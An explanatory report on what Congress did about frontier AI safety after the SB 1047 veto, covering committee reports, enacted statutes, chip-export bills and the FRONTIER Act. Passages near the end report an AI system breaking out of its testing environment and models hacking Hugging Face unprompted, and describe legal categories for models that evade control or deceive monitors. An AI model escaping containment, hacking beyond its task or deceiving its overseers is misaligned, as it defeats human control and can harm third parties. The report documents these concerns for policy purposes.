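# What Congress did on frontier AI after California's SB 1047 was vetoed

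## The SB 1047 veto and the argument that Congress should act instead

Between May 2024 and early December 2026, the US Congress produced two reports on artificial intelligence, dozens of bills and drafts, and a few statutes. But no act of Congress requires private developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to assess, report or reduce severe risks under threat of a penalty.

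In 2024, California's legislature approved Senate Bill 1047, which would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Several prominent opponents, including OpenAI and two senior California Democrats in the House of Representatives, had argued that the federal government should set such rules.

Two years after the veto, Congress had not enacted guardrails for frontier AI. In mid-September 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported dozens of AI bills across the two chambers, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Donald Trump still opposed regulation. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only step Congress could plausibly take before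 the November elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs. After the elections, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard as something the results could bring.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, and both chambers passed it at the end of August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to any "covered model", meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds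 each year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

The bill's term for catastrophic risk was "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a crime. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

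SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The developer had to follow the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.

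Other duties would have applied for as long as the model was in use. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, a senior officer would have signed an annual statement, and the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Employees who reported violations or dangerous models would have been protected from retaliation.

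The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and order a developer to stop. The legal standard was "reasonable care", and a court could consider how good a developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it and how it compared with its peers' protocols.

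Wiener had already made concessions by then. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes mid-August amendments, several of them suggested by the AI company Anthropic, that narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred and removed the threat of perjury charges for developers who wrongly certified a model as safe.

SB 1047 would not have applied "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter, so even if the governor had signed the bill, Congress could have replaced it at any time by passing its own law.

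### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate. He did not base the veto on the view that the job belonged to Congress. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored how a system was used and would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not it worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted any rule to be based on an empirical study of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

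The text of the bill supports the first objection. The state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the bill for as long as the cost condition stood. But this objection is hard to reconcile with the second, because the first is a reason for a wider law and the second for a lighter one. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from his office, Senator Scott Wiener summed up the veto message as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

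Newsom sided more with the bill's supporters than with its critics on who should regulate AI. He rejected the view that California had no role in matters touching national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted - especially absent federal action by Congress", if it was based on evidence. On the same day, the Office of the Governor of California (2024) announced that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and other academics would help the state develop guardrails for generative AI.

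### The case for federal rules

On August 7, 2024, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener the first letter about the bill from a member of Congress (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She did not ask for federal rules instead. She argued that the science was too young, since no standardized tests could yet show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm, and that the bill based legal liability on guidance that did not exist. Lofgren thought the bill overemphasized hypothetical dangers at the expense of discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. She also warned that developers would stop releasing open-source models, which others can download and modify, if they were liable for what strangers did with them.

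Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) made similar points on August 15 when they asked Newsom to veto the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also opposed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune (2024) reported.

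Most of these objections would apply to any government. If there are no reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, a federal law that depends on them is as premature as a state one.

The argument about Congress appears in plain terms on August 19, when Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the California State Assembly. They pointed out that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against federal preemption in the past. But there were times, they wrote, when "the federal interest is substantial" and states should defer to federal legislative efforts, and SB 1047 dealt with such a subject. They gave several grounds:

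- A model that California kept from open release could appear in another state and reach Californians over the internet.
- The better protection against AI-assisted weapons was federal control of the physical tools needed to make them.
- Only the federal government could negotiate international agreements on AI.
- The American lead over China was not guaranteed, and a badly made law could damage it.

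The point about state borders is weaker than it looks. Wiener had already told Lofgren that the bill's duties came with doing business in California, wherever the developer had its offices, so a company that wanted Californian customers could not have avoided them by moving to Texas. Still, a developer with no business in the state could have ignored the bill, while a federal law would have reached any such developer inside the United States. The point about international agreements is hard to dispute, but it does not show that a state must wait for one.

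OpenAI (2024) made the fullest version of the federal case two days later, in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Much of the letter is about expertise. Judging whether a model could help build a biological or nuclear weapon requires knowledge held by the defense and intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. Kwon argued that states competing for the same few specialists would dilute the federal government's expertise. He also argued that one set of federal policies would encourage innovation better than a "patchwork of state laws", and would help the United States set global standards and stay ahead of China. Kwon wanted the federal government to be the main regulator of AI, as it is of the telephone and the internet. States could still regulate narrower subjects such as deepfakes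 and bias in hiring.

The expertise argument is the strongest of these. SB 1047 gave the central role to an attorney general's office and a new nine-member board, neither of which had access to classified weapons research. The bill partly addressed this by requiring developers to consider guidance from the federal institute. The patchwork of state laws was still a forecast in August 2024. Kwon named no state law that conflicted with SB 1047. According to a California State Senate release, the first state frontier safety laws came later, in California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois in 2026.

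OpenAI named three federal bills that it supported. One would have given the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would have widened access to research computing, and a third would have paid for AI education. Kwon introduced them as examples of a "series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", but as described in the letter, none would have required a developer to do anything.

Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) states, "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance."

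### The reply that Congress would not act

Supporters of SB 1047 pointed to Congress's record. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren on August 11 that, apart from the ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". Congress had passed no law on data privacy or net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike), and none against the harms of social media beyond the TikTok ban. California had meanwhile legislated on all three. In response to the complaint that the science was immature, Wiener said that draft federal guidance already existed, that the largest developers had promised the White House to run safety tests, and that a legislature that waits for complete clarity never passes anything.

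Anthropic (2024) is the more telling source because the bill would have regulated the company, which had doubts about the text. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this. He conceded that, in theory, catastrophic risks touch national security and might be best handled at the federal level. In practice, Anthropic was "concerned that Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". The company expected the potential for serious misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks within perhaps one to three years, that is, between August 2025 and August 2027.

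OpenAI and Anthropic, writing on the same day, largely agreed on which level of government suited the problem but differed on whether Congress would act soon. If Congress was about to legislate, a state law would add little and might get in the way. Otherwise, the veto meant that no binding rule would exist for some time. Wiener described the result this way, saying that developers of extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

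After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had asked for it, urging them to lead on national legislation. MacKenzie explained in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* that the group pressed for the parts of SB 1047 those members had said they liked, such as whistleblower protection.

### What would count as Congress acting

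Members of Congress can do a lot about AI without changing the law. A committee or working group may publish a report with nonbinding recommendations, as the Senate's AI working group did in May 2024 and a House task force did that December. A member may also circulate a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment that has no procedural standing. Once a member introduces a bill, it gets a number and goes to a committee, where most bills stop. If the committee takes up the bill, it holds a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The House and the Senate must then pass identical text, either as a separate bill or within a larger one such as the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense bill. Finally, the president signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. After the November 2026 elections, Londono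 (2026) warned in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that new AI legislation would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

Congress also has limited time to pass a bill. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end expires. Its sponsors then have to reintroduce it and start over, whatever stage it had reached. The 118th Congress ran from January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025, so it had about three months left when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The 119th began that same day and ends on January 3, 2027. As of early December 2026, its unpassed AI bills have about four weeks left to become law.

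Four questions separate a binding federal frontier safety law from the rest of this activity:

1. Did the measure become law?
2. Does it bind the private developers of frontier models, as opposed to federal agencies or the people who use AI?
3. Does it concern severe risks, such as mass casualties or very large damage?
4. Can someone enforce it, with a penalty for a developer that does not comply?

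The White House commitments that Wiener and OpenAI both cited fail the first and fourth questions because they were promises that a company could drop. A statute against sexual deepfakes might be strict and enforceable but would still fail the third. SB 1047 would have passed the last three if Newsom had signed it, but it would have been a state law.

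## The step-by-step view: two reports and the AI laws that Congress passed

The two bipartisan groups that studied AI for Congress in 2024 wanted it to legislate in small steps, each aimed at a problem it already understood, and to leave enforcement mostly to existing agencies. Neither group set out to write a federal version of SB 1047. The Senate group published its report four months before Newsom's veto, and the House group published its report less than three months after.

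### The case for small steps

Part of the argument is for a sectoral approach, in which Congress looks for the gaps in each field's regulation and fills them. On this view, Congress does not need a single AI law or a new AI agency, because the harm an AI model can do depends heavily on what people use it for. The same model can plan a holiday or recommend a dose of a drug, and the Food and Drug Administration already has staff, legal powers and decades of experience with drug doses. Much existing law also applies to AI already. For example, a lender may not turn someone down because of race, whether a loan officer or a program makes the decision.

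The rest of the argument is that Congress is likely to make mistakes without the reliable tests that Lofgren had found missing. It can fix a narrow law fairly easily, but a mistake in a broad law affects every company that has built its business around the law, and many of them will resist a change. Narrow bills are also easier to pass, because members have to agree about only one harm at a time. Shortly before the House group finished its work, MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led it with the Democrat Ted Lieu, wanted to break regulation into "bite-sized pieces" that would not block future advances.

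This is a good argument for most uses of AI, but much weaker for frontier models. Sectoral regulators oversee particular uses, and a company training a general-purpose model has not settled on one. Someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack is not a regulated institution like a bank or a hospital, and no existing agency has the job of inspecting the model beforehand. Correcting the law as problems appear also works badly if the first problem is a mass-casualty attack.

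A supporter of small steps can answer that they could also lead toward frontier rules. Congress could fund better tests, then assign a public body to run them, and only then decide whether to require them. Both reports contain parts of that sequence, so readers can check how far Congress followed it.

### The Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group consisted of the Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In 2023 they arranged three briefings for their colleagues, including the first classified briefing for all senators devoted solely to AI. They then held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman attended the first, along with union presidents and civil rights leaders. Later forums covered subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national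 security, and one was about safeguarding against AI risks.

On May 15, 2024, the senators published their roadmap, which contains no bill text. AI does not fall within any single committee's jurisdiction, and the senators meant to complement the committees' work, so they gave the committees a long list of subjects. The roadmap usually "encourages" the relevant committees to consider, explore or develop something.

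The report's most concrete proposal is to spend "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation", though some press accounts describe the $32 billion as a total rather than an annual amount. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created earlier. The senators wanted to reach that level as soon as possible, using emergency spending to close the gap, and also supported more money for defense.

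They were more tentative about frontier models. They encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They suggested that the committees base a "risk regime" on what models can do and update it regularly as research advanced. If tests could not measure a capability directly, the committees should look for proxies to use in the meantime. The computing power used in training, on which SB 1047 relied, is one proxy.

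The working group asked the committees to develop a framework for testing before release that "specifies what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". It did not ask for the requirement itself, which SB 1047 would have imposed.

The roadmap also covered long-term risk. The senators asked the committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. They also wanted a method for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department restricts information about nuclear weapons. Classification could keep a model off the market altogether, so the senators were considering a stronger measure than any in SB 1047.

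But none of this had a deadline. The 118th Congress had less than eight months left, and committees could ignore any suggestions they disliked.

### The House task force report

House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up their own task force in February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Its report came out on December 17. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) counts 66 findings and 89 recommendations across 15 chapters, though the task force's cover letter gives 85 recommendations. According to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025), the task force's assignment included detailing the "regulatory standards and congressional actions needed".

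The task force adopted seven principles, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers lists in its *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report*. One is to regulate AI sector by sector, another is to take an incremental approach, and a third is for lawmakers to ask whether a problem is new. If AI has only made an old problem more common, existing law may be enough. The remaining principles cover innovation, protection from harm, the government's own use of AI, and keeping people at the center of policy.

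Following this reasoning, the task force found only limited evidence for restricting open models and recommended that the government keep monitoring their risks. SB 1047's opponents could cite this finding, since Lofgren had warned that the bill would discourage developers from releasing such models. The task force's report has no separate chapter on catastrophic risk or on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Its national security chapter is mainly about how the armed forces and their rivals adopt AI.

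The chapter on preemption is also restrained. The task force explained that Congress could displace state AI laws in several ways, such as setting a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not, but it recommended only a study of the AI rules that already apply across sectors.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored binding rules for advanced AI, criticized the report over catastrophic risk. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, viewed it much more favorably. NetChoice's *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI* found "many strengths and a few gaps" in the report, but called it "far from a comprehensive blueprint".

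The task force responded to complaints about gaps by saying that no single bill could be final when the technology was changing so fast. Lieu made the same point in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024), admitting that "we don't know what we don't know" and calling the report "only the first step".

The step-by-step view is a fair reply to anyone who wanted one statute to settle everything. It is a weaker reply to the Center for AI Policy, because a Congress that legislates in small steps still has to decide which risks to address first. One of the task force's two leaders later treated frontier models as a priority by sponsoring the FRONTIER Act.

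### Two modest bills that failed

When the House report appeared, the Senate already had two bills that closely fitted the step-by-step view. One of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have written the US AI Safety Institute into law. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, and it tested models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI had told Wiener that it supported the bill. The Senate working group had also cited the bill, but for its prize competitions in AI research.

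The VET AI Act would have directed NIST to write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators who check a developer's claims about the safety and testing of its systems. Audits are hard to compare without agreement on what auditors should examine, so a later law requiring audits could have built on these guidelines.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved both bills on July 31, 2024. Their supporters failed to get them enacted that December, and the bills expired when the 118th Congress ended.

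Neither bill would have counted as a binding federal frontier safety law, since developers could have refused a test or an audit without penalty. But the bills are the best way to judge the step-by-step view on frontier models, because they were so modest. They had sponsors in both parties and would have helped fill the gap in knowledge that Lofgren and the task force gave as a reason for caution.

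The bill failed partly because of its timing. Republicans were about to take over the White House and the Senate and had little reason to rush through a bill that would entrench an institute created under President Joe Biden. A stricter bill with compulsory tests would probably not have passed either, since Congress could not agree even on voluntary ones.

After this failure, the institute still existed only by executive decision, so the Trump administration could change it without asking Congress. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission with less emphasis on safety and more on American competitiveness.

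### What Congress enacted

Congress did pass some AI legislation in this period. The table applies the four questions from the previous section to the most relevant measures, including one still pending.

| Measure | Law? | Binds developers of frontier models? | Concerns severe risks? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sections of the fiscal 2025 NDAA | Yes, December 2024 | No, the Defense Department | In part, on nuclear weapons | No |
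| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes, May 2025 | No, people who post images and online platforms | No | Yes |
| AI sections of the fiscal 2026 NDAA | Yes, December 2025 | Only as military contractors | In part, on security and advanced AI | Through contracts |
| Chip bills for the fiscal 2027 NDAA | Not yet | No, makers of chips and chipmaking equipment | Indirectly | Yes, under export law |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the clearest success for the step-by-step view. The Senate working group had supported considering a law against sexual images shared without consent, and a year later Congress passed one. The House vote was 409 to 2, and Trump signed the act on May 19, 2025. Knowingly publishing such images, including realistic ones made with AI, is now a federal crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Online platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid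 request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission, an existing consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

Congress was able to quickly write a binding technology law with real penalties because the harm was easy to describe and already happening, and victims could testify about it. Catastrophic misuse of a frontier model was still mostly a forecast, which makes a similar majority much harder to build. The act covers some frontier developers that also run social networks, but only as platforms, and it does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

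The defense acts deal more closely with severe risk, but their requirements fall mostly on the Pentagon. In the fiscal 2025 act, which Biden signed on December 23, 2024, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the safeguards on nuclear weapons, including the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use them. Other sections set up trial projects, such as using AI to improve work at military depots and shipyards, and none of these provisions bound private developers with no defense business.

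The fiscal 2026 act, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, went further. It required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes AGI and how the military should oversee very advanced systems. This met part of the Senate working group's request, but only for the armed forces. The act also required the Pentagon to write security standards to protect the AI it buys from dangers such as theft and tampering, and to include them in its contracts.

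Those security standards are the closest any of these statutes comes to a frontier safety duty. SB 1047 also began with protection against theft. But the Pentagon's standards apply only through a contract, which a company can decline, and they cover the security of what the military uses, not whether a model is safe to release to the public.

The same act lets the government restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. These restrictions carry penalties and apply to private parties, but those parties are investors. Attempts to use the bill to preempt state AI laws failed.

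No statute enacted between then and early December 2026 required developers to assess or reduce severe risks. At the end of the year, the defense bill was again the most likely route for AI legislation, this time for chip controls.

### The pending defense bill for fiscal 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares that bill with the Senate text, which was still the version approved in committee.

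The chip measures needed the support of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He signaled it for the first time on December 3, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed from Politico. Leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include three bills, whose contents Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described:

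- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips of the Blackwell class to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely, in data centers abroad, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chip sales.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
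- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. After negotiations, companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

The year before, Nvidia had lobbied with White House backing to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing on December 3 that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, supports all three bills, so the coalition is bipartisan.

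These bills are arguably a product of the step-by-step approach. In May 2024 the Senate working group had asked committees to look into security mechanisms on high-end AI chips, and the Chip Security Act would make a version of that idea a legal requirement, enforced by an existing agency. The bills would also affect who can train a frontier model, since training one takes large numbers of advanced chips.

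However, they would do little about the risks that SB 1047 addressed. An American developer could buy the same chips as before, train a model with them and release it without any test. Keeping the chips from China may make it less likely that a hostile government builds a dangerous model, but a model built in California could still help someone carry out an attack.

As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text of the defense bill, though Faisal reported that it could come within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Both chambers still had to pass this one before the 119th Congress ends on January 3.

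## Binding duties on developers: the frontier bills that were not enacted

Chip controls would leave American developers free to release whatever they built, so some members of Congress wrote bills to put duties on the developers themselves. They argue that companies should not be the only judges of whether their own models are safe. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Her Republican partner, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said developers should show they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use.

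Most large developers had already made voluntary safety commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders on September 16, 2026 that such commitments went "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups wanted the government to set standards and independent auditors to check compliance.

By then the sponsors could also point to actual incidents. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in July that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes how OpenAI models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face without being told to, and how members of both parties responded with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. These events weaken Lofgren's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 dealt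 mainly with hypothetical dangers. But they were break-ins, so they support rules on containment and incident reporting more directly than rules on biological weapons.

### Two Senate bills for federal testing

On December 19, 2024, two days after the House task force published its report, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced a much stricter measure. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and available to American users. The models also had to be either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

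The bill set no minimum training cost. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model counted as its developer, so a small company that adapted someone else's model could have come under the bill. SB 1047 had avoided this with separate thresholds for fine-tuning.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers and review their models before deployment. It also would have required developers to meet cybersecurity standards, included penalties, and covered advanced chips and cloud computing. The office would have overseen only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, but it could have studied other dangers and reported them to Congress.

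The staffing plan fits OpenAI's argument that only the federal government has the necessary expertise. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, would each have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. However, the senators introduced the bill 15 days before the 118th Congress ended. Its last recorded action was referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Romney then retired.

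Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938. The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but assigns oversight to the Energy Department, which already oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to take part in a federal evaluation program and supply information about their models. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

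This is close to the step-by-step sequence, except that developers could not refuse the tests. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee when it was introduced, and no later action is recorded. A year later the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) linked to the text of S. 2938, so they were asking for a vote on their 2025 bill, not a new one.

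### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. One of them, Scott Peters, had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Peters warned in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the "window to get AI policy right is closing".

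The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of the following:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
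- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", whatever its size. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. Whenever a frontier developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any risk assessments it has carried out. It must report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and must notify law enforcement within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

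Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control both count as incidents. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. This matters because a regulator that learned only of disasters could do little to prevent them.

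Under the bill, a "large" developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers matters such as its risk thresholds, its cybersecurity and how it decides whether to release a model. The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for these frameworks. The developer must follow its own framework, so breaking a promise that used to be voluntary could bring a federal penalty. An outside auditor checks compliance every year. Large developers must also register with the department, disclose major owners and report regularly, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally.

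A developer counts as "very large" if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It has all these duties and must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its framework. The verification organization judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and must report at least every six months.

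A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to judge because a verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack. If the verifier recommends changes, the developer must describe its response within 14 days, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether it is adequate. But the bill does not list rejecting a recommendation as a punishable violation.

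Most of these duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general could sue, as could state attorneys general who choose to receive the reports.

In more urgent cases, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the developer can ask for a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on finding that the risk still exists. Disobeying an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to 10 years. The bill would also stop the president from using any other power to block a model on these grounds.

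If enacted, the FRONTIER Act would be a binding federal frontier safety law. But the last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill's July 23 referral to the House Energy and Commerce and science committees. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a markup in September and wanted to add rules on containing models.

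### How the bill would treat a mid-sized developer

Suppose a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and over the past 36 months it has had $3 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on AI. It meets both tests for a large developer but neither test for a very large one. Even if its revenue doubled to $6 billion, it would stay in the large tier until its AI spending reached $10 billion.

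The table compares the developer's duties with those it would have had under SB 1047, assuming the model cost more than $100 million to train.

| Duty | FRONTIER Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report on each new model | Yes | No, but it must keep detailed test records |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Yes, to the Commerce Department | Yes, to California's attorney general |
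| Register and disclose major owners | Yes | No |
| Hire a licensed verification organization | No | No |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order | Yes |
| Be able to shut the model down fully | No | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | No | Yes |

SB 1047 would have been stricter about release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would mostly decide for itself whether to release a model, within its published framework and the department's minimum rules. The federal bill is stronger once a danger is imminent, since the commerce secretary could stop the model before going to court.

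The penalties also differ. The FRONTIER Act would allow a penalty of up to $30 million if the company published its framework 30 days late, even if nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would have allowed up to $20 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $200 million in computing to train, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### The proposals of November 2026

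In September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 qualified support two years earlier, was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the leaked draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent.

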